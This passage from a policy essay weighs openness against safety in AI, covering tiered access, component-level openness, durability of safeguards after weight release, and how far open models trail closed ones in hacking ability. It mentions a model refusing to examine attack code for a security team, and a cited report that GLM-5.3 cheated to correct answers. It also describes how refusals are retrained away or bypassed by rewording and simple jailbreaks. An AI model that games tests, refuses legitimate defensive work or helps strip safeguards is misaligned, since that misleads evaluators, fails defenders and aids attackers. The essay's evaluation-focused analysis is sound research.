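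Toh and Jain propose three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously and whose weights can be open. "AI for Exploration" is for research and business, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is available only to vetted organisations, and its weights are never public. Özcan and colleagues had already proposed tiers to guide developers in deciding what to release, whereas Toh and Jain want public bodies to decide who may use what.

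A system gets a score of 1, 2 or 3 for each of four things: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A homework helper that could work unsupervised for long periods and act on other systems might score 1 for purpose but 3 for autonomy, which would put it in the frontier tier. Developers therefore cannot avoid the controls by calling a powerful system educational.

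Breadth of access, X, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously). The widest access allowed is the largest X that keeps the expected risk R within a limit set by the regulator:

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

K is the strength of the controls that remain, such as logging, patching and the power to revoke access. K falls as X rises, and at X = 1 the developer has no control left. If a more capable system is riskier under the same controls, X must fall to keep R within the limit.

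The technological view, as the formula states it, assumes that wider access affects risk only by weakening the controls. The formula has no term for harm that defenders prevent because they have the model too. If Saxe is right about computer security, wider access to some capabilities could lower the total risk, and the rule would restrict them anyway. Toh and Jain present their curves as illustrations, so they offer no measurements that would settle the matter.

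Restricting access as models become more capable is also less new than their contrast suggests. According to the 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, which opposes the practice, OpenAI and Meta were converging on publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. The proposal would make this a public rule and apply it to every developer.

Toh and Jain also want a standard. They suggest an international body that would publish the criteria for each tier, the evidence required and the conditions of access, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's protocols. Such a standard would manage the trade-off without removing it. They admit that some developers will publish their models anyway, and claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

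### The danger of concentrated control

The main reply to all three arguments is that keeping models closed creates its own safety risk. Restrictions leave the most capable models with a few companies or governments, which could use them against everyone else. A rule that reduces misuse by outsiders may therefore increase misuse by those who control the models. This risk is missing from the earlier table of ways to release a flaw-finding model, which covers only what users did.

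This fear dates back to at least 2016, when Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and choose its values. Bostrom accepted that openness might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits, but he found other political consequences more troubling. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper against unrestricted release, now says that preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

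The essay in AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of firms. Axios reported that critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors.

Amodei agrees that concentrated power is dangerous. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use superior AI to gain permanent military supremacy or repress its own people, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret. But open weights would not prevent that, because the state would not publish its best model. He would rather deny such governments advanced chips.

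A related answer is that publishing weights spreads less power than it seems to. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) argues that leading firms can release models and still dominate through infrastructure, data and control of standards. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* likewise warns that selective openness can strengthen a company's position without redistributing control. Even according to the essay in AI Frontiers, only a few rich firms may be able to afford frontier models, and they may not keep sharing them.

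These answers only partly rebut the reply. A published model that is a few months behind the best gives customers an alternative when a host raises its prices or refuses a legitimate request, as Hugging Face found. It does much less to restrain a company or government that has a stronger model and means to misuse it. Toh and Jain concede that their scheme would concentrate capability, and they expect broad access for researchers and auditors to reduce that drawback but not remove it. Portable formats could also make it easier for customers to switch hosts without anyone publishing weights, but each host would still decide what to do with its own best model.

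## The view that each part of an AI system has its own trade-off

The arguments for and against openness mostly concern model weights. Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI system is open or closed, because a system has many parts and a developer can publish some while keeping others private. Experts interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) used "open" to mean anything from free of charge to completely transparent about how developers built the system.

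Several frameworks grade openness. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Irene Solaiman's six-step scale from fully open to fully closed and the three-class Model Openness Framework. Nobel and colleagues prefer to assess each part of a system separately, an approach they call "differential openness".

### Eight parts, each with its own risks

Nobel and colleagues think policymakers took the simple choice between open and closed from ordinary software, where openness depends mainly on the source code. They divide an AI system into eight components: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and labour. To illustrate the benefits of openness, they imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman crossing a street at night in a wheelchair.

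Access to the training data would let investigators check whether it included enough night scenes and enough people like her. Open data therefore helps researchers and, ultimately, the people a system would otherwise fail. Researchers also found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset that popular image generators were trained on. The main risk of opening data is to people whose medical records or private photographs are in it. Developers also take a risk, because copyright holders can sue them more easily once the data is visible.

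Independent experts with access to the weights could test whether the model gave some pedestrians too little priority. Open weights also help people who cannot afford to train a model, such as a team in Nairobi or São Paulo that wants to adapt one for local farming. The public bears the risk, since nobody can recall the weights or stop people from removing the safeguards. Licence terms also vary. DeepSeek permits commercial use and any modification of its R1 model, while Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence for Llama.

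Publishing source code lets other researchers check a developer's methods and, if it includes the training code, try to repeat the training. Nobel and colleagues barely mention code in their account of safety risks, though rivals at home and abroad can build on published code.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a provider adds to users' requests. xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic and xAI publish their prompts, so users can see whether an instruction explains strange behaviour. OpenAI and Google keep theirs private, which makes it harder for people to get around the instructions but hides the companies' choices.

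Operational controls and records include content filters, test reports and logs. The car's logs might show that it had misclassified the woman as a shadow, which would help investigators and people at risk from the same fault. But openness about these controls and records can also weaken safety directly. People who make deepfakes can test them against a public detector and adjust them until they pass, and attackers can use error logs to find a system's weaknesses. The messaging service Signal keeps its spam filter private for this reason, although it publishes other code. Some safety tools work less well once attackers can study them, which complicates François and colleagues' case for making such tools open.

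Compute means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Wider access to it lets more outsiders test models, but it also helps rival states, and American-designed chips have powered much of China's AI development. The application layer is the software through which people use a model. When that software is open, small firms can build services more cheaply, but attackers can more easily find ways round its filters.

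Labour covers who can work on AI and speak freely about it. Protecting employees who report dangers helps the public, but Nobel and colleagues warn that expanding the workforce too quickly without shared standards can lead to risky practices. They use "openness" too broadly here, because a visa rule has little in common with a published file. Technical standards could also do little about visas.

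Nobel and colleagues also surveyed ten well-known models, most of them from 2025. Six had public weights. Only Nvidia's Nemotron-4 had public training code. Its training data was partly open, and the other nine models' data was private. None of the ten had public logs or performance records from daily use. Developers who call their models open therefore tend to publish the weights but withhold records that would help outsiders hold them to account.

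US law may encourage developers to publish weights but withhold safety tests and logs. A developer who publishes weights "as is" can argue that it no longer controls what people do with them. A developer who publishes safety tests and logs may be giving future plaintiffs evidence of negligence. Nobel and colleagues conclude that publishing weights, the most irreversible kind of openness, may carry the least legal risk.

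### How the parts affect one another

Even if each of the eight components could only be fully open or fully closed, there would be 2⁸, or 256, combinations. The components also interact. For example, an open application gives its users little independence if it relies on a hosted model with hidden rules. Nobel and colleagues call this "cascading closedness". Their risks can also combine. Özcan and colleagues point out that publishing training data and code alongside the weights helps scientists reproduce a model, but also makes it easier to retrain the model for harmful purposes.

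Treating the parts separately shows that some of the trade-offs are artificial. A company that keeps everything private could probably publish a harmless system prompt or a summary of its tests with almost no added risk. The disagreement about dual-use capabilities remains, because those capabilities are in the weights. Nobel and colleagues describe the trade-offs as enduring and do not claim to resolve this disagreement. They want policymakers to adjust the openness of each component as the consequences become clear.

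### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues would make access to a model's weights depend on evidence of its safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could offer downloads only to approved researchers, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. A sandbox would allow more limited access, letting researchers use a model without receiving its weights. The developer would not release a model too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

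The evidence could be a "safety case", which AISI uses to combine precise claims about a system's safety with supporting evidence and reasoning. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

Companies currently make inconsistent decisions. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the comparison is weak evidence that R1 was equally dangerous.

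The approved-download tier looks fragile, because a single leak would have the same effect as publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues themselves doubt that licences offer much protection, citing a report that Chinese researchers had used Llama for military purposes even though its licence prohibited this. A sandbox avoids the risk of a leak but keeps the researcher dependent on the host.

Tiers would mostly ease the trade-off for scientists. A hospital or small company that wanted a restricted model for everyday work would probably not qualify. Özcan and colleagues also accept that future models may be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

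### Missing institutions

Few people outside the leading companies have the expertise to judge evidence about the most capable models. Asawa and Gonzalez argue in their June 2026 essay, *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, that this lack of independent expertise is the central problem. They take the dangers of misuse and concentrated power seriously, and think the polarised debate has distracted people from ways to address both together.

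They argue that regulation will fail if almost all the experts work for the companies that governments want to regulate. They also argue that open science needs new institutions, because universities no longer have the resources to work at the frontier, and that these institutions "should sit between secrecy and unrestricted release". The institutions would be non-profit bodies that do advanced research, study safety, train researchers and policymakers, and responsibly share what they learn.

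AI companies decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much they can publish. Asawa and Gonzalez want proper rules for this access. They compare their idea to the patent system, which gives inventors temporary protection in return for making their knowledge public, and to medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside researchers help validate them. They also note that independent scientists understood enough about nuclear weapons to challenge government policy, even though the programmes were secret.

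OpenMined blames the design of today's systems and wants new protocols, whereas Asawa and Gonzalez think the problem is a lack of institutions. They would welcome secure ways for trusted researchers to examine a model's internals, but no protocol can choose those researchers fairly, pay them or protect their independence. If Asawa and Gonzalez are right, even an excellent technical standard would leave the public relying on companies' word about their most capable models.

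Asawa and Gonzalez are less convincing about how the institutions would stay independent. They propose permanent support from governments, philanthropists and industry, including the leading laboratories. Money and computing power from those laboratories could recreate the conflict of interest the institutions are supposed to avoid. Asawa and Gonzalez observe that the laboratories began with similar aims, then adopted for-profit structures to pay for their research. They think guaranteed funding would keep the new institutions from doing the same, but give no estimate of the cost.

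The institutions would also improve public knowledge more than everyday access. During the incident, Hugging Face's security team needed a model that would read its logs, and a better-informed regulator could not have provided one.

### Open on paper

Publishing more components may not produce the benefits people expect. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) separates three things that discussions of openness often treat as one: the properties of a release, such as its licence; the actions it makes possible, such as modifying the model; and its intended effects, such as giving users more autonomy. The paper draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions among machines, people and organisations, including when every component works as designed.

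In their fictional example, an organisation builds a language model for a dialect spoken by a minority community and publishes the weights, code, training data and documentation. The licence allows anyone to use, study, share and change the model. On most checklists, the model is fully open.

Paris and Rismani draw five lessons from the ways this release could fail. Openness depends on its setting, so the model gives the community little if its members lack the money or skills to adapt it. Wider social constraints also matter, since local regulations may restrict the community's digital services and AI developers may never discuss their work in the dialect. People may also misunderstand what "open source" means and not realise that they can download and alter the model. The organisation may depend on somebody else's dataset, so it cannot guarantee that later versions will be open. Finally,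 openness can decline over time if local institutions cannot maintain the model without the original developer's help.

This case is invented, so it cannot show how often such failures happen, but each step is plausible. It does show the limits of a standard that only lists published files. A standard could require clear documentation in the community's language, for example, but that would not provide the money for computers or staff.

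### A hosted model with public records

A developer might publish a model's evaluation results, its safety tools and a summary of its training data, but keep the weights, source code and system prompt private. In Nobel and colleagues' terms, the operational controls and records would be largely open, the data slightly open and the weights closed.

| Expected benefit of openness | Does this model provide it? |
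|---|---|
| Comparing it with other models | Yes, if other developers use similar tests |
| Knowing what it learned from | Partly, because a summary leaves out detail and outsiders cannot check it |
| Reusing its safety tools | Yes, including with open-weight models |
| Finding faults from outside | Partly, through the interface and on the provider's terms |
| Studying its internal workings | No |
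| Reproducing its training | No |
| Running it on private machines | No |
| Altering it, or keeping an old version | No |

Buyers, regulators and other developers gain the most from this arrangement. The provider can still monitor misuse and repair the model, but it risks attackers studying its published filters. Cascading closedness limits the benefits, because outsiders cannot confirm that the hosted model uses the developer's published safety tools.

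People who want control over a model gain very little. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for users of open models. One member called the source of language models "economically useless" and considered the weights far more valuable, because people can adapt them for their own purposes. That user would think this developer had opened the wrong components. Hugging Face would also have gained little. Good evaluation results might have warned its team that the model would refuse to examine attack code, so the team could have kept an open-weight model ready, but they would not have prevented the refusal.

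### Partial openness as a label

The developer in this example could advertise its model as "partly open", although customers would depend on the developer almost as much as they would with any other hosted model. Critics call this "openwashing". Nobel and colleagues cite a survey of 40 text generators described as open, in which roughly the bottom third offered the weights but little or no detail about anything else.

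The Open Source Initiative rejects the idea of a spectrum of openness. Its *An explanation of why there is no "degree of open"* argues that a prisoner who can walk in the yard is still not free, and that partial freedoms are only "degrees of deprivation". A strict definition makes it harder for companies to benefit from the reputation of open-source software without meeting its standards. But the Initiative's definition accepts a detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself, so the Initiative also had to decide how open each component must be.

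Supporters of differential openness can answer that vague labels are the problem, and that developers should state exactly which parts they publish. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* offers four categories: fully open source, compliant with the Initiative's definition, open weights, and partially open. A system in a higher category meets all the requirements of the lower ones. The hosted model in the example would qualify for the lowest category at best, and a buyer who knew the scheme would not expect to download its weights.

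Some evidence suggests that detailed reporting reveals differences that the word "open" conceals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on what they disclose about their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher as a group than the eight closed developers in every area, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Yet Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes DeepSeek and Meta, two major open-weight developers, as quite opaque. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

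Nobel and colleagues weaken this reply by proposing the term "open spectrum AI" for systems that are free and publicly available "to some degree". Companies could market almost any system under that definition. The paper's component-by-component table is a better defence against openwashing because it shows what a company has withheld.

Being precise about which components are open matters most when openness brings legal advantages. Nobel and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for favouring some open-weight models without requiring their developers to disclose the training data or fine-tuning methods. If lawmakers want outside scrutiny, they could reserve those advantages for developers who publish the components needed for it.

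## Whether safeguards can survive the release of model weights

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the model, which it would keep if it published only its system prompt or test reports. This makes weights the hardest case for anyone who thinks the trade-off between safety and openness is artificial. If developers could build safeguards that stayed in place after people downloaded and altered a model, they could publish the weights and give up much less safety. Researchers have made real progress on this for dangerous knowledge, mainly in biology, but much less for skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, where open models are now only months behind the best hosted ones.

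### What remains in the file

A hosted model's filters are usually separate programs that check requests and answers, and a provider needs logs and customer accounts to monitor people or ban them. The weights don't include these filters, logs or accounts. A company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers can add filters again, but as AISI points out, nobody can apply them universally, because customers who dislike them can run the model somewhere else.

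| Safeguard | Where it is | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, bans | On the provider's computers | Works only where a host chooses to use it |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Comes with every copy, but people can train it away |
| Missing knowledge | In the weights | Lasts until somebody supplies the knowledge |
| Resistance to retraining | In the weights | Makes changes more expensive, by an uncertain amount |

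Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, by rewarding it when it declines them. Most of the model's knowledge comes from earlier training, and refusal training mostly changes when the model uses it. Anyone with the weights can change the model's behaviour again through further training, with a tiny fraction of the data and computing power used to build it.

Refusals can also fail when nobody has changed the weights. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports giving the model thirty openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. CAISI then set it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none. The model had learned to recognise malicious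 wording, but professional security testers and criminals can word this kind of task in the same way. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it did not test versions with the refusals removed.

OpenAI assumed that refusals could be removed when it prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. It retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it. Wallace and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already placed below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI then published gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks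 and presented no comparable tests.

OpenAI was right to test the effects of retraining, since the risk from an open-weight model depends on what it can do after determined people have modified it. But the results hold only for the retraining methods OpenAI tried, and people will keep inventing new ones as long as copies of the model exist.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, AISI and others. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed material useful in making biological weapons.

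The filter first flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a small language model to check whether each flagged document contained dangerous knowledge. Because the slower model processed only flagged documents, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Retraining can quickly undo a refusal because the model already has the knowledge, whereas a model that never learned a subject has to learn it from the beginning.

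An attacker could use more than 300 million tokens, which is only about 0.05% of the tokens used in the models' original training. But the attacker would have to collect specialised text and pay for a longer training run, and both requirements would exclude many people who can download a ready-made model with its refusals removed.

A more serious weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied at run time, for example through a search tool. The researchers found that another safeguard, added after training, gave some protection against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for, and does much less to stop an expert who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them.

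Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried a finer filter that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens did less damage to the model's other abilities than removing whole documents, and it became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered one in medicine. That model was still far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the trend would have to continue over a very wide range to reach systems of that size. A larger model might also be better at inferring missing facts from related science that the filter left in.

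For this kind of danger, part of the trade-off looks artificial. A developer that was going to publish an unfiltered model could publish a filtered one instead, and almost all its users would have the same access at less risk. But people who need the missing knowledge for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers, would have to get it from a hosted model or supply it themselves.

### Training a model to resist changes

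Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model for harm during training, and adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of real retraining.

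Results like this are difficult to trust. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined several such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that safeguards that had looked durable could fail after small changes to the test. The developer has to prepare in advance for attackers who can study the finished model and try one approach after another without anyone noticing.

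Özcan and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that tamper resistance and "unlearning" (trying to erase knowledge from a trained model) either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get round. They think it is far too early to give up on these methods and want developers to invest more in them. That is sensible advice for research, but a developer deciding today whether to release a model's weights should assume that a capable attacker can remove any safeguard added after the main training. Locking the weights to approved hardware might protect them better, but people could then run their copies only on that hardware.

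### Why skill at hacking is harder to leave out

Recipes for weapons make up a small part of a training set, but knowledge of software flaws is found throughout ordinary programming material. A programmer repairing a memory error has to understand how it arises and what it lets an intruder do. A filter strict enough to remove this knowledge would probably ruin the model as a programming assistant, which is the main use many people have for it.

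GLM-5.3 suggests that post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, can also add dangerous skills. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Filtering the original text would have made a difference only if it had also removed the general skill that post-training built on.

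Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company had expected, but Axios reported that Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. A developer could leave out such training and publish a less dangerous model. But once the weights were public, someone else with enough skill and computing power could add the training, so tests of GLM-5.2 in June could not have shown everything the model might later be made to do.

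### How far open models trail closed ones

If safeguards in open-weight models are unreliable, the remaining protection is the time it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. AISI's July 2026 comparison is the most detailed public attempt to measure that lag in hacking ability.

AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and working out how a program functions without its source code. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was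 five months older.

AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 company machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and even then was not among the best closed models for hacking. Together, the two kinds of test showed open models lagging closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

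The open models were cheaper on the short tasks as well as on the long network attack. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other companies but used the developers' own prices, so actual costs may differ.

AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to get the most out of them. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-protected company's, since it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also had fewer networks than short tasks, and it could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It therefore considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence. The tests covered only hacking,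 and AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In July, before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the model on the same network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack or the ExploitBench tasks.

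Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months in a study of 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the newest estimate, combines several tests into one index and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For AI ability in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The narrowing that AISI reported may therefore not have continued, but the studies use different tasks, so comparing them cannot establish a trend.

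The estimated lag between closed and open models also depends on how it is measured. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, describes the common approach of comparing the dates when a closed model and an open model first pass a certain score. DeepSeek R1 passed one such mark 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The first model to pass a mark has often had some luck, and closed models are usually tested more, which gives them more chances of a lucky score. This would make the lag look longer than it is. If the gap is changing, it is also unclear whether 4.3 months describes the gap when the closed model appeared or when the open one caught up.

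All these figures compare what models can do, not what the public can do with them. CAISI and AISI tested the American models on ExploitBench with their outer safeguards switched off. A criminal using the public versions would face filters that the testers did not, so the best open model might already be more useful to that person than a stronger hosted one.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai began a two-week hold on the weights of GLM-5.3. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. It also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: a system that screened risky requests, another that monitored the model's work, and training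 that taught the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is in the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model after release.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered while they use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. After Z.ai's restrictions ended, GLM-5.3 spread quickly, and Hugging Face has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

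By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In another test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks when given six hours, and Mythos 5 completed 247.

Outside testers then confirmed that the model was a large advance for open-weight models. CAISI published its findings on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

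The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic, multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, and it followed a progression the company first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

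On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, after testing GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It had to revise that view within a month, after giving GLM-5.3 the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which are based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 5.22 and GLM-5.2 with 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious stage of attack on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679.

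The institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points because it never submitted its code for scoring on 32 of the tasks. After the institute changed three settings for how the model's reasoning was passed back to it, the score rose more than thirteenfold. A developer that tests a model badly before release could therefore sincerely believe it is harmless, and users who later found better settings would discover that it is not.

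These tests do not show that GLM-5.3 can break into a fully protected browser. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that separates it from the rest of a computer. The flaws were also public, so the model's training data may have included solutions. Pogorelec reports that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined in a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in open-source code. GLM-5.3 may perform worse on software that was not in its training data.

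That uncertainty also affects estimates of the lag. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, or 61%, counting the best of three attempts. In July, it had given Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2% on the same benchmark. If CAISI calculated the two scores in a similar way, an open model matched the April breakthrough by the end of August, less than five months later. Barry's estimate of six to seven months covers a wider range of hacking skills, in which GLM-5.3 may have advanced less.

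Defenders also gained from the model. Z.ai reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel, some of them about 40 years old. Their severity is less clear. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as "medium-to-high" in severity, whereas Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It could have done all this without publishing the weights. Publication additionally lets defenders use the model privately without a provider's permission, as Hugging Face had needed to do.

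Attackers are using open models too. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The Japanese institute cites a case in which intruders installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over. Neither case shows how much damage the attackers would have done without AI.

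### What keeping a model closed achieves

If open models follow within months, hosting a model mainly gives defenders a head start. What that is worth depends on how fast they work. Suppose defenders get access to a new closed model on its first day and use it to find and repair dangerous flaws, and that it takes them h months to halve the number still open. If an equally capable open model arrives after L months, the share of flaws still open at that point is

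2^(−L/h)

| Head start | Halved every 2 months | Halved every 6 months | Halved every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 84% | 94% | 99% |
| 4 months | 25% | 63% | 89% |
| 7 months | 9% | 45% | 82% |

With these invented repair rates, a head start of four to seven months greatly helps the maker of a self-updating browser but does little for a hospital whose equipment runs on software that nobody has updated in years. A two-week hold, like Z.ai's, does little for anyone unless the defenders with early access concentrate on the few most dangerous flaws.

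The calculation also depends on defenders having access to the closed model. Organisations without access start their repairs when the open version is released, the same day attackers get it. A provider that restricts a model to a few organisations therefore protects the software they maintain and everyone who uses it, but gives other defenders no head start.

Each new generation of closed models starts another such period, so hosting delays unrestricted access repeatedly, not just once. If the lag stays at around six months, the public never has unrestricted access to the latest six months of advances in capability. But the lag depends on what publishers of open models decide to do and how quickly they improve, and closed companies control neither. It could also grow if those publishers held back their strongest models for longer.

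Lawfare's July commentary anticipates a time when everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos 5 at building attacks, and it is far too large for an ordinary computer's memory. Its 753 billion parameters would take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each, though an organised gang could rent machines with enough memory to run it.

Giving defenders a head start of a few months would achieve much less in biology than in cybersecurity, because biological defences can take years to develop. But in biology, leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is a more durable safeguard than training the model to refuse requests. A developer of open-weight models therefore has good reason to filter biological data before training, and to decide separately for each new model whether its hacking ability is safe to release.

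## Whether a provider can tell a defender from an attacker

A developer that keeps a model hosted because of its hacking ability still has to decide which customers may use that ability. Security staff and criminals often send much the same requests, so it is hard to tell from the text of a request who sent it. OpenAI and Anthropic now vet customers and relax their filters for those who pass. A shared format for these checks may be the most practical standard available for easing the trade-off between safety and accessibility, but how well it worked would depend on how often attackers passed them.

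### The break-in at Hugging Face

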